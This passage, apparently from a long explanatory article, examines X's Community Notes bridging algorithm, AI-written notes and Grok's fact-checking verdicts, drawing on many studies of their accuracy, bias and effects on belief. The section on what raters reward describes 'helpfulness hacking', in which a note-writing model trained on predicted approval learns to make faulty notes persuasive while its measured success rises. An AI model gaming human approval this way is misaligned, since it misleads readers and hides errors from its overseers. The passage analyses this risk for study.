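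A second experiment that year was less favourable to crowds. Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, collected 12,883 ratings of 135 popular articles from low-quality sources within 72 hours of publication. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021), by two of the researchers, reports that crowds matched the professionals' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, while a single professional matched the others 72.8% of the time. Crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning method for combining the ratings reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a professional on the same articles.

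Sanderson and Tucker suggest several reasons for the difference. Many of the articles in the first study were months or years old, so the facts were better established, and some came from mainstream outlets. Participants in the first study also read only headlines and openings, while those in the second received whole articles.

Community Notes raters also judge fresh posts, so their task is more like the second study's. Unlike either study's crowd, they are helped by a note that usually cites evidence. They also choose what to rate, so a simple vote count would let supporters of one party win if they rated the posts they care about in large numbers.

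### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

X therefore uses a *bridging algorithm*, which favours notes that people with opposing views both rate as helpful. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the program's original title, set out the method. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm then fits a model to all the ratings at once:

predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

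The algorithm estimates raters' viewpoints from the ratings alone, by giving similar scores to people who tend to like and dislike the same notes. On X, negative scores mostly correspond to the left and positive scores to the right. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product in brackets is positive and accounts for some of the rater's approval. Only approval that leniency and viewpoint don't explain counts towards the note's helpfulness.

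Suppose 100 people rate note A. All 90 raters from one side approve it, and all ten from the other side reject it. Note B gets 70% approval from each side. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the two sides have viewpoints of +1 and −1, and the average and everyone's leniency are zero.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from the +1 side | 100% | 70% |
| Approval from the −1 side | 0% | 70% |
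| Share of all raters who approve | 90% | 70% |
| Note's viewpoint in the model | 50% | 0% |
| Note's helpfulness in the model | 50% | 70% |

For note A, the model fits the first side's approval as 50% + 50% and the second side's as 50% − 50%. Note A's helpfulness would still be 50% if 900 more people from the first side approved it. Note B has less support overall but scores higher.

According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the main scoring model requires a published note to have a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and to pass several smaller checks. The real helpfulness scores are relative to the overall average, so they aren't on the same scale as the percentages in the example.

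The model also pulls every note's helpfulness towards zero, which has most effect on notes with few ratings. Laprevotte shows that this is like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero:

helpfulness = average unexplained approval × number of ratings / (number of ratings + 9)

"Unexplained approval" is what remains of a rating after subtracting the average, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint term. A note needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40 if its unexplained approval averages 0.6, and 36 if it averages 0.5.

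This penalty stops a few friends from publishing a note by themselves, but it also holds back good notes that few people see. A mildly favorable rating can even lower a note's score. If the note with 18 ratings receives another rating with an unexplained approval of 0.3, its score falls from 0.400 to 0.396 and it no longer qualifies.

### What published notes do

Experts have found published notes accurate on at least one subject. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 JAMA study in which Matthew Allen and others rated 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines as entirely accurate. But good sources on vaccines are plentiful, and people wrote those notes before X allowed AI writers.

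People share a post less once it has a note. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) followed 237,180 posts with notes and found that a note reduced later spread by 61.2% on average, though by less for influential accounts. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) found that reposts fell by 46%, and that likes, replies and views also fell.

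These reductions apply only after a note appears, which happens on average 26 hours after the post. Laprevotte cites earlier research in which about 80% of a post's engagement had happened by then. Cutting the remaining 20% by 61.2% reduces the post's total spread by about 12%.

X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes, and in research that Laprevotte cites, 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never showed any. If posts with and without published notes were equally popular, notes would cut the spread of all these posts by only about 1%. The true figure is probably higher, because popular posts attract more raters, but the calculation shows why X wanted more notes sooner.

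According to *Trust the crowd*, YouTube began testing a system similar to X's Community Notes in 2024. In January 2025, Meta announced that Community Notes would replace its expert fact-checking program, but it has published only 6% of proposed notes. TikTok launched its own version in April 2025.

### A field trial of AI-written notes

The first independent test of AI notes on the live platform ran from November 2025 to January 2026. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built a system that used Grok-4-fast to search the web and X for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and write it. The system skipped 29% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading and another 7% for lack of evidence. It published 1,614 notes for rating, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts. Together, the AI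 and human notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

Raters across much of the political spectrum tended to prefer AI notes, even though they knew which notes came from AI. On the scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among politically neutral raters. The gap was similar among left-leaning raters but about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. In Li and Bakker's main statistical model, the advantage disappears at a viewpoint score of about 0.55 on the right, and raters further to the right prefer human notes. On the left, the advantage doesn't disappear until about 1.0.

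When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings matched 71% of the time. In 54% of the remaining comparisons, the AI note got the higher rating.

Yet X published only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. The main reason was probably that AI notes tended to come later. X made posts available to AI writers only after enough users had reported them, whereas people could write a note immediately. On posts that had both kinds, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes a median of 22, so the scoring penalty for having few ratings affected AI notes more. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18.

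Raters can also attach reasons to their ratings. They praised the sources in AI notes more often than those in human notes, and found the AI notes less argumentative. The AI writer cited the news agency Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for people, who relied much more on other posts on X. But among raters with a complaint, 37% called the AI note unnecessary, compared with 26% for human notes. The AI writer often took jokes, satire or opinions literally and corrected them.

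*AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the policy research organisation R Street Institute, reports the opposite result on publication. In data from September 2025 to March 2026, X published 18.0% of notes from 24 AI accounts and 8.9% of human notes. The two findings are compatible because they use different samples of human notes. R Street Institute counted every human note, including those on obscure posts that few people would ever rate. Li and Bakker's human notes were all on posts that users had already reported, and did about twice as well as the average human note.

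Unnecessary notes were also a problem in this larger group. One AI writer correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. An unnecessary note like this counts as a false positive for a checker, even if the note is accurate.

### How an AI writer works

Anyone can apply to run an AI writer, according to Miller and colleagues, who develop Community Notes. A new writer submits 50 test notes, which X checks automatically. At least 95% must contain working links and at least 98% must be free of abuse. A small model called ClaimOpinion also estimates whether each note answers the post's claim without adding opinion, and enough notes must score about as well as published ones. Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 went on to submit notes for rating, and 19 are still active.

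The number of notes an AI writer may submit each day then depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes submitted

The count leaves out some notes that too few people have rated. An AI writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% can submit 500, the maximum. Among human notes that have reached a verdict or have at least ten ratings, 10.4% end up rated helpful and 9.0% not helpful. An AI writer with that record would have a hit rate of 1.4%, the difference between those two figures, and could submit about five notes a day.

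The largest writer is the Community Writer, which X's own team runs. A selection model first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a published note. Two versions of Grok, the company's language model that also answers users' questions on X, then research each selected post and write up to three notes apiece. One version has extra training on what Community Notes raters found helpful.

Several filters reject most of the drafts. One predicts whether raters will find a note helpful. Another compares the note with the 100 most recent successes and the 100 most recent failures, to avoid repeating a mistake. A third checks screenshots of the post and the cited pages. For example, if a note says that a photo is from an earlier event, the source must show the same photo.

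The table follows posts from the largest feed, which requires the least evidence that users doubt a post, over four weeks in June 2026.

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| Entered the feed | 682,889 |
| Passed the selection model | 116,649 |
| Received a draft note | 76,787 |
| Received a submitted note | 8,981 |
| Received a published note | 946 |

After submission, another model checks each note's ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed. It can delete a note after five ratings, or after three if its prediction has very high confidence. Deleted notes still count against the writer's daily limit.

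From 2 to 29 June, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. It was also faster than the writer in the field trial. When it and another writer proposed notes on the same post, its note came first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted. Of all posts with a published note, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal, so AI writers and people each covered posts the other missed. By September, X was publishing 86% more notes a day than a year earlier.

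### What raters reward

Publication shows that raters approved a note but doesn't show that the note is accurate. The selection model, the main draft filter and the deletion model all predict approval, and the training that turned Grok into a specialised note writer also used predicted approval.

In a hypothetical example, a writer submits 1,000 notes, of which 50 contain a serious error. Raters approve 12% of the accurate notes and 6% of the faulty ones, so X publishes 114 accurate notes and three faulty ones. Training then makes the faulty notes as convincing to raters as the accurate ones. X now publishes six faulty notes, but the writer appears to have improved because its publication rate has risen from 11.7% to 12.0%.

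Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed letting AI write notes while only people rate them, and using the ratings to train the AI. They warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write polished, well-sourced notes that persuade raters but aren't true. Better models could make such notes harder to catch by assembling convincing evidence for almost any claim.

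Raters do reward some things that help accuracy. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* found that notes linking to unbiased sources receive better ratings, which gives writers a reason to cite them. But a real, respectable source may not contain the claim it is cited for, as Wiki Education found with AI-written articles. In Li and Bakker's trial, raters with complaints called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones, 24% against 23%. The AI notes did better mostly on complaints about sources and tone.

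Li and colleagues suggested giving raters AI assistants. One model would argue against a note and look for contrary evidence, another would defend it, and the rater would decide between them. This could expose a misused source that a hurried rater would miss, though the assistants might overlook the same errors as the note's writer. The screenshot filter, a more limited safeguard, is already in use.

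Li and Bakker, the R Street Institute, and Miller and colleagues all measured success mainly by ratings. None reports having experts check a random sample of published AI notes for accuracy, as the JAMA study did for vaccine notes. Such a check would be fairly easy, because X releases every note and rating, and it would show whether approval is becoming a less reliable sign of accuracy.

Seeking approval can also affect which posts get notes. A writer whose daily limit depends on its hit rate does best by choosing subjects on which left and right can agree. According to R Street Institute, 22.2% of AI notes about celebrities and entertainment were published, compared with 15.8% of political notes and 13.2% of notes on war and conflict. Human notes had lower rates on all three. In the largest feed, the Community Writer could reach 73.4% of the posts with published human notes without its selection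 model, but 55.8% with it. Some misleading posts on divisive subjects may go without an AI note because the model predicts that raters won't agree, even if the facts are clear.

### Too few raters

AI can write almost unlimited notes, but only volunteers can rate them. In June 2026, 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer than the ten ratings that a note effectively needs for publication. Laprevotte found that about a third of the unpublished notes that failed only the helpfulness threshold would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% received no ratings from established contributors after their first day.

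AI notes use raters' attention more efficiently than human notes do. R Street Institute counted 304 ratings for each published AI note and 908 for each published human note. Even so, raters marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times in seven months, which would take about 6,900 hours at an assumed 90 seconds per rating.

Miller and colleagues argue that selecting, filtering and deleting notes saves raters' time. Deletion also gives great weight to the first few people who rate a note. The deletion model takes into account which side they come from, but three or four ratings are weak evidence of what a large, divided group thinks. The Community Writer can withdraw a note on less evidence than the bridging algorithm requires to publish one.

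X has also tried having people improve AI drafts. In Collaborative Notes, which began in February 2026, Grok writes a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions written by early May, on 10,600 posts. The revisions raised helpfulness scores, but only 1.8% of the versions were published, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. Because some posts had more than one version, the share of posts with a published note could be higher, but it is at most about 3%.

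A shortage of raters was again one likely cause. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. Only 41% of those who rated a first version came back for the second, so each revision had to persuade a largely new group of raters. Those who took part were more politically polarised than other raters, and 83% had already earned the right to write notes themselves. About 5% of the suggestions objected to using AI at all. But the project did widen coverage, since 76.5% of the posts had no other proposed note.

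Li and colleagues also raised the risk that more AI notes could discourage the volunteers on whom the system depends. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* reports that 30,000 to 40,000 people a month wrote notes in 2024 and that the number mostly fell in 2025. Much of that decline came before AI writers were producing many notes. R Street Institute found that the number of human notes stayed between about 54,000 and 70,000 a month through March 2026, which suggests that AI had not yet driven people away, though its data end before the Community Writer reached its June share.

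### One company in three roles

Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Human authors also contributed unevenly. In 2024, the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of the published notes, but that 1% was hundreds of people with different interests and sources of information. Indicator objected that a program meant to broaden the range of voices now depended on a few operators, whose choices of model and settings determine which languages and subjects get notes.

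By June, one operator was writing more than half of the published notes. SpaceXAI runs Community Notes, makes Grok and operates the Community Writer, so it sets the rules under which its own writer competes. Grok also filters the notes it drafts, so it may miss its own errors. Even among the human-written notes in Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% cited a Grok page as a source.

X's head of product, Keith Coleman, replied in Indicator that users value the AI notes, and pointed to the increase in published AI notes. This answers the complaint that readers don't want AI notes, but not the one about concentration. Miller and colleagues give a stronger reply, that the Community Writer uses only the public interface and has to meet the same entry requirements and daily limits as its competitors. Its code, the scoring algorithm and the ratings are all public, and human raters decide which notes appear.

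These protections are considerable, because an outsider can rerun the scoring and would have a good chance of noticing if X gave its own notes extra points. But open code doesn't remove every advantage. X prohibits other developers from using its interface or content to train large AI models, while SpaceXAI trained a version of Grok specifically on Community Notes data. Competitors can therefore copy the Community Writer's design but may be unable to match its main model. Raters also can't correct a bias in what the writer leaves out, because they see only the notes it submits.

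### Publishing by precedent

In November 2026, Laprevotte proposed a way to publish more notes without more work from raters. A new note would appear once the ratings supported it at least as strongly as they had supported several notes X had already published.

The rule compares notes on eight measures, four for each political side: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters with strong political leanings. Suppose X once published a note with six supporters and two opponents on each side. A new note with seven supporters, one opponent, and at least as many raters with strong political leanings on each side would beat it on some measures and match it on the rest.

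To qualify, a new note must match or beat at least five published notes on all eight measures, and no rejected note may match or beat it on all eight. It also needs support equal to at least about eight typical ratings, and must still qualify after the rule adds one imaginary rating of maximum opposition. The earlier notes can be on any subject, because the comparison uses only people's ratings.

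Laprevotte tested the new rule by replaying the ratings of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. X had published 91,670 of them. The rule would have published 105,019, including 35,945 that X had not. For notes that both published, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours, a small gain against an average delay of 26 hours. The rule would also have missed 22,596 notes that X published, so Laprevotte suggests adding it to the existing system, which would then publish 39% more notes than X did.

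Laprevotte judged the quality of the added notes using ratings that the rule had not used, from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random. Excluding "somewhat helpful" ratings, 85.8% of these ratings for the added notes were "helpful", compared with 90.8% for all the notes X had published. About a third of the notes that the rule published early no longer qualified once all their ratings had arrived. Rechecking the early notes and removing those that no longer qualified would leave 22,351 added notes with a helpful share of 91.0%, about the same as for X's own.

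Adding the rule would make it harder for a coordinated group to suppress a good note but easier to get a bad one published. In simulations, a single established account could suppress 5.6% of the published notes it targeted, down from 24.4% under the main scoring model alone. But five such accounts could get 17.7% of the pending notes they targeted published, up from 4.0%. Requiring each note to qualify even without its strongest supporting rating would lower that share to 11.9%, but would cut the number of added notes to 19,927. All the raters, including the random ones, judged whether notes were helpful, so the replay can't show how many added notes are accurate.

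## Grok and other chatbots as fact-checkers

A Community Note appears only after enough people have rated it. X users who don't want to wait can ask Grok, which usually posts a verdict in the same thread about a minute later. Nobody reviews the verdict before readers see it, so if Grok is wrong, readers will be misled unless they doubt it.

### "Is this true?"

A user can ask Grok for a verdict by replying to a post, tagging "@grok" and asking a question such as "is this true?" X made this free for all users in March 2025. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 exchanges from nearly three months after the launch. In 17.8% of them, the user wanted Grok to verify something. Others wanted general information, support in an argument, a joke or an edited picture. About three-quarters of the users appeared only once, though the random sample may have missed other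 requests from some of them. Most of Grok's answers reached small audiences.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) gives the largest count of fact-checking requests. It found 1,671,841 in English between February and September 2025, addressed to Grok or to the account of Perplexity, an AI search company. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. A later version of the study lowered the count to 1,555,275.

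People still ask Grok to check claims. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) sampled 10% of the requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true" or "factcheck this". The sample held 47,899 requests, which implies about 8,000 a day in total. Some users tag Grok to mock the person who posted, and a language model classified about a quarter of the sample as rhetorical or as containing no question.

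Wack and Warren recovered Grok's answers on 24,439 posts. Grok rated 40.0% of the posts true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and gave no verdict on the rest. Of the posts it rated either true or false, 51.4% were rated true. Other checkers rarely tell people that something they doubt is correct. X's rules prevent Community Notes from displaying notes that confirm a post, and only 8% of the verdicts from 39 professional fact-checking organisations were "true". Grok differs because it answers whatever users ask, while fact-checkers choose which claims to check. But the 51.4% is based on Grok's own verdicts, so the share of these posts that are true may differ.

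### Agreement with professionals

Renault and colleagues compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched theirs 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. In the September 2026 version, which Wack and Warren cite, three hired professionals rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

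The gap between Grok and the professionals shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4. With so few posts, chance could account for several points of that change. The version of Grok may also matter, because the earlier study found that models queried directly through a programming interface agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. Still, the newer result suggests that Grok differs from a professional about as often as another professional would. This is partly because the posts were hard to rate, since the professionals disagreed with each other on about two in five.

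The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one answered "true" and the other "false". If each of those posts was either true or false, one bot was wrong each time, so their average error rate was at least 6.8%. The actual rate is probably higher, because both bots can make the same mistake.

Wack and Warren report much higher agreement. In a sample of sincere requests, a Perplexity model confirmed 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These figures exclude Grok's mixed verdicts and claims that Perplexity couldn't resolve. Of the 167 mixed cases that Perplexity could resolve, it rated 100 as accurate. Much of the disagreement between checkers may therefore be about whether a partly true post counts as true.

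Newer chatbots also make many mistakes on questions about elections. ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, tested chatbots on such questions for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 84% of the questions accurately and Grok 4.3 answered 66%. Accuracy across the models fell by 16 percent when the researchers asked in Spanish, often because the answers left out qualifications or exceptions that a voter would need.

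Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that four chatbots failed on 90% of election questions in a study by Forum AI. An answer failed if it had a problem with accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error.

### Bias or a real difference?

Renault and colleagues found that users of both parties question posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats, and that Grok and Perplexity were both more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. People who ask Grok are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who ask Perplexity are much more likely to be Democrats, so the pattern doesn't depend on which party's supporters use the bot.

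It could mean that the bots are biased, or that the questioned posts from Republican accounts are more often false. Suppose users question 1,000 posts from each party. The table shows how a fair checker and a biased one could flag the same number from each.

| | Party A, fair checker | Party B, fair checker | Party A, biased checker | Party B, biased checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 300 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
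| False posts flagged | 240 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| True posts wrongly flagged | 70 | 80 | 150 | 80 |
| All posts flagged | 310 | 240 | 310 | 240 |
| Share of true posts wrongly flagged | 10% | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| Precision | 77% | 67% | 52% | 67% |

To tell the two cases apart, someone, ideally a politically balanced panel, has to judge the posts independently. The panel can then compare how often the checker wrongly flags each party's true posts and what share of each party's false posts it catches. Comparing precision would be misleading, because even the fair checker has lower precision for party B, whose posts are false less often. Researchers could also attribute the same claim to politicians from different parties and see whether the checker's verdict changes.

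Like the bots, professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary people rate Republican posts as less accurate than Democratic ones. Indicator's *Effects of fact-checking interventions* describes an earlier working paper by Renault and colleagues in which Community Notes flagged Republicans more often than Democrats. Those notes need approval from raters who usually disagree, so one side's bias is less likely to explain that result. A real difference in accuracy is therefore the better explanation for much of the gap, though the bots could still add some bias.

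The difference also applies only to the posts that users question. If users question almost everything from one party's accounts but only the most doubtful posts from the other's, the share of questioned posts found false will differ between the parties even if they are equally accurate overall.

How a company sets up a chatbot can also change its verdicts. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two checkers from GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and was instructed to express a left-leaning outlook, and the other had the right-leaning equivalent. Across two studies, the left-leaning checker labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines correctly, and the right-leaning one 80% to 86%. Both used the same model, so the sources or the instructions probably caused most of the difference.

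### Verdicts before the evidence

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation, studied about 130,000 posts that Grok made about the Israel–Iran conflict during its first days in June 2025 (*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, 2025). Nearly half of these posts were about misinformation and verification.

In one case, an uploader presented an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport as real footage from Tel Aviv. The video had more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok 353 times to ask about it, and Grok answered 312 times. Its answers sometimes contradicted each other within the same minute. Some placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some described text that didn't appear in the video.

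Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of Grok's answers said the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport, and another 3% said the damage was real but somewhere else. A screenshot shows the note in place at 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it a minute later. Grok used the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, but still sometimes called the footage real.

A checker is weakest early in an event because it depends on what others have already published. In the first hours, it may find many reports about the event but nothing about a particular video. When users asked about another AI-generated clip, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok judged it real and cited coverage by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The coverage was credible but didn't show that the clip was genuine, so the better verdict would have been "not enough information".

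Grok can answer that it is unable to verify a claim. A viral post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. DFRLab read more than 170 of Grok's replies about it, and all of them gave this answer.

Asking a second chatbot doesn't necessarily help. During the same conflict, a false story spread that China had sent military cargo planes to Iran. According to The New Arab's *AI chatbot Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran conflict*, the X accounts of both Grok and Perplexity confirmed it. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked 11 leading chatbots about the claim six days after it first appeared, and six of them repeated it as fact. The spread of false reports over those six days may have given the chatbots more pages that seemed to support the claim.

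Similar failures occurred when war broke out between the United States, Israel and Iran on 28 February 2026. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) found that Grok gave wrong dates and places for footage, confused real images with AI-generated ones, and changed its answers depending on the wording or language of the question. The review describes examples but does not measure an error rate.

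Since February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested chatbots on claims it checks. Its reporters ask Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about a claim just before publishing their article on it, so the chatbots can't copy the charity's answer. The chatbots have made many errors, including describing a fake council poster as official and AI-generated political banners as real.

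Chatbots did much better in a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that they mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. They were less likely than search engines to repeat these falsehoods uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Journalists had probably already investigated many of these stories, whereas Full Fact deliberately asked about claims before its own findings were available.

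X users usually ask Grok about a post before other people have finished checking it. Of the 968 questioned posts that Wack and Warren found had eventually displayed a Community Note, only 55 displayed one before the first request to Grok. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after that request. Someone who asks Grok in the first hour may get a worse answer than someone who asks the next day, and X doesn't require Grok to correct the earlier answer.

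Grok may also reduce the human checking that it relies on. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, the numbers of contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projected trend, though other changes at X could have contributed. Bobek and colleagues found that a request to Grok didn't predict whether a post would later receive a correction, which is some evidence against Grok directly replacing human checking.

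### What a verdict does to belief

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested how a chatbot's mistakes affect people who see them in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Half of the headlines were favourable to Democrats and half to Republicans. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others decided whether they would share it. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to see no fact-checks, human fact-checks or ChatGPT's fact-checks, or to choose whether to open ChatGPT's.

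In a test of ChatGPT 3.5, which is now obsolete, the model correctly identified 18 of 20 false headlines and was unsure about two. Of 20 true headlines, it confirmed only three, was unsure about 13 and labelled four false.

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. Human fact-checks raised it by about 18 percentage points, while ChatGPT's had no significant effect. When ChatGPT labelled a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.75 points. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9.12 points. These last two results come from only four true headlines and two false ones, so the effects might be larger or smaller for other headlines.

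The human fact-checks worked mostly by raising belief in true headlines. This helps explain why ChatGPT did so little good despite identifying most of the false ones. People already doubted many of the false headlines, and ChatGPT rarely confirmed the true ones.

He and colleagues tested much better checkers, based on GPT-5.1, on 705 Americans in two studies. Participants rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with one of the checkers, and rated it again. The checkers could search the web and were told to include professional fact-checking sites where possible.

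| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, correct verdict | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, wrong verdict | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, correct verdict | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, wrong verdict | +0.45 | +0.27 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict changed trust about as much as a correct one, so readers evidently didn't recognise enough of the errors to cancel their effect. At the first study's rates, a checker that judged 85% of true headlines correctly would raise average trust in them by about 0.65 points. Those headlines would gain trust they deserve, but the other 15% would lose about a point.

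"Unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in false headlines in both studies, but they lowered trust in true headlines in the first study and raised it slightly in the second. DeVerna and colleagues found that belief rose in uncertain cases, but that result may therefore depend on the wording of the answer or on the particular headlines. He and colleagues also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the shifts may come from participants trying to give the expected response.

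Knowing that AI produced a fact-check doesn't seem to make people ignore it. Chae and Tewksbury (2024) found this in three experiments with 3,978 people, reported in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*. In Renault and colleagues' survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, verdicts from Grok and Perplexity made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew which model had given the verdict, reactions to Grok split along party lines, while reactions to Perplexity did not.

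Studies disagree on how much politics affects people's responses to AI fact-checkers. *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026) describes experiments in the United States and Britain in which AI checkers lowered belief in false news more than human checkers did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about equally to both. In He and colleagues' studies, the checker's political leaning made little difference, even though participants usually noticed it. When they could choose, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning checker and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. People may therefore choose a checker for its politics and still accept a verdict that contradicts their views.

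### Posts without a verdict

A checker can also change how much people believe posts it never examined. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues described the *implied truth effect*, in which people find headlines without a warning more believable when some false headlines carry one. Readers may assume that the checker also examined the headlines without warnings and found no problem.

Suppose a feed contains 1,000 posts, of which 300 are false. If a checker examines all of them and correctly flags 240 of the false ones, only 60 of the remaining 760 posts are false, or 8%, so a reader has good reason to trust unflagged posts. If the checker examines only one post in ten, it flags about 24 false posts and leaves 276 among the other 976, or 28%, which is barely below the original 30%. A reader who believes the checker examined every post will then trust the unflagged ones far too much.

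Few posts on X display a Community Note, even among those that someone has questioned (3.3% in Wack and Warren's sample). A missing note could mean that nobody proposed one, that raters disagreed, or that the post was true. Grok can avoid some of this ambiguity by answering "true", but only people who open the replies will see its answer, and nobody asks Grok about most posts.

The opposite problem is the *tainted truth effect*, in which a mistaken warning lowers trust in accurate information. More warnings can therefore reduce the first effect but increase this one, unless the checker is accurate enough. Wack and Warren suggest that platforms test public notes confirming true posts, held to the same standards of evidence and agreement as warnings.

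### Do the sources support the answer?

Grok often doesn't give readers a source they can use to check its verdict. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30.4% of its answers included a link or named a source, 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. When Grok did name a source, the study did not record whether that source contained the claim.

Four researchers who had tested ChatGPT on headlines later examined what chatbots cite. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave models more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged. With web search, GPT-4o included a link in 64% of its answers. In 46%, it linked to the PolitiFact article about that claim. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could also search, included a link in only 14 answers.

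Finding the right page improved the models' scores far more than extra reasoning did. The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1 on how well they reproduced PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Without search or other help, standard models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, the best score reached 0.90.

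However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the model mainly had to find the matching summary and copy the label. This shows that a chatbot can be good for looking up a professional's finding, but not that it could have reached that finding itself. Most of the claims were also too old to test it on breaking news.

The sources that GPT models cited were mostly reliable but leaned left, even when the researchers excluded PolitiFact. The search system might favour left-leaning sources, or the most reliable pages about these claims might come from them, but citation counts can't show which explanation is right.

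A model can also misread a source even when it has the full text. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, gave three AI tools 102 papers that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms. Only 18 of the papers discuss it in any depth. All three tools identified those 18, but they also classified between 40% and 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. As a result, only 21% to 35% of the papers each tool selected discuss the pattern in any depth. A chatbot that makes this mistake could cite a paper as evidence on a subject that the paper barely discusses.

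Two experts found the same tools' literature summaries largely accurate, though not very insightful. So an answer can be mostly correct even when the model is wrong about how much a source contributes to it.

### Grokipedia

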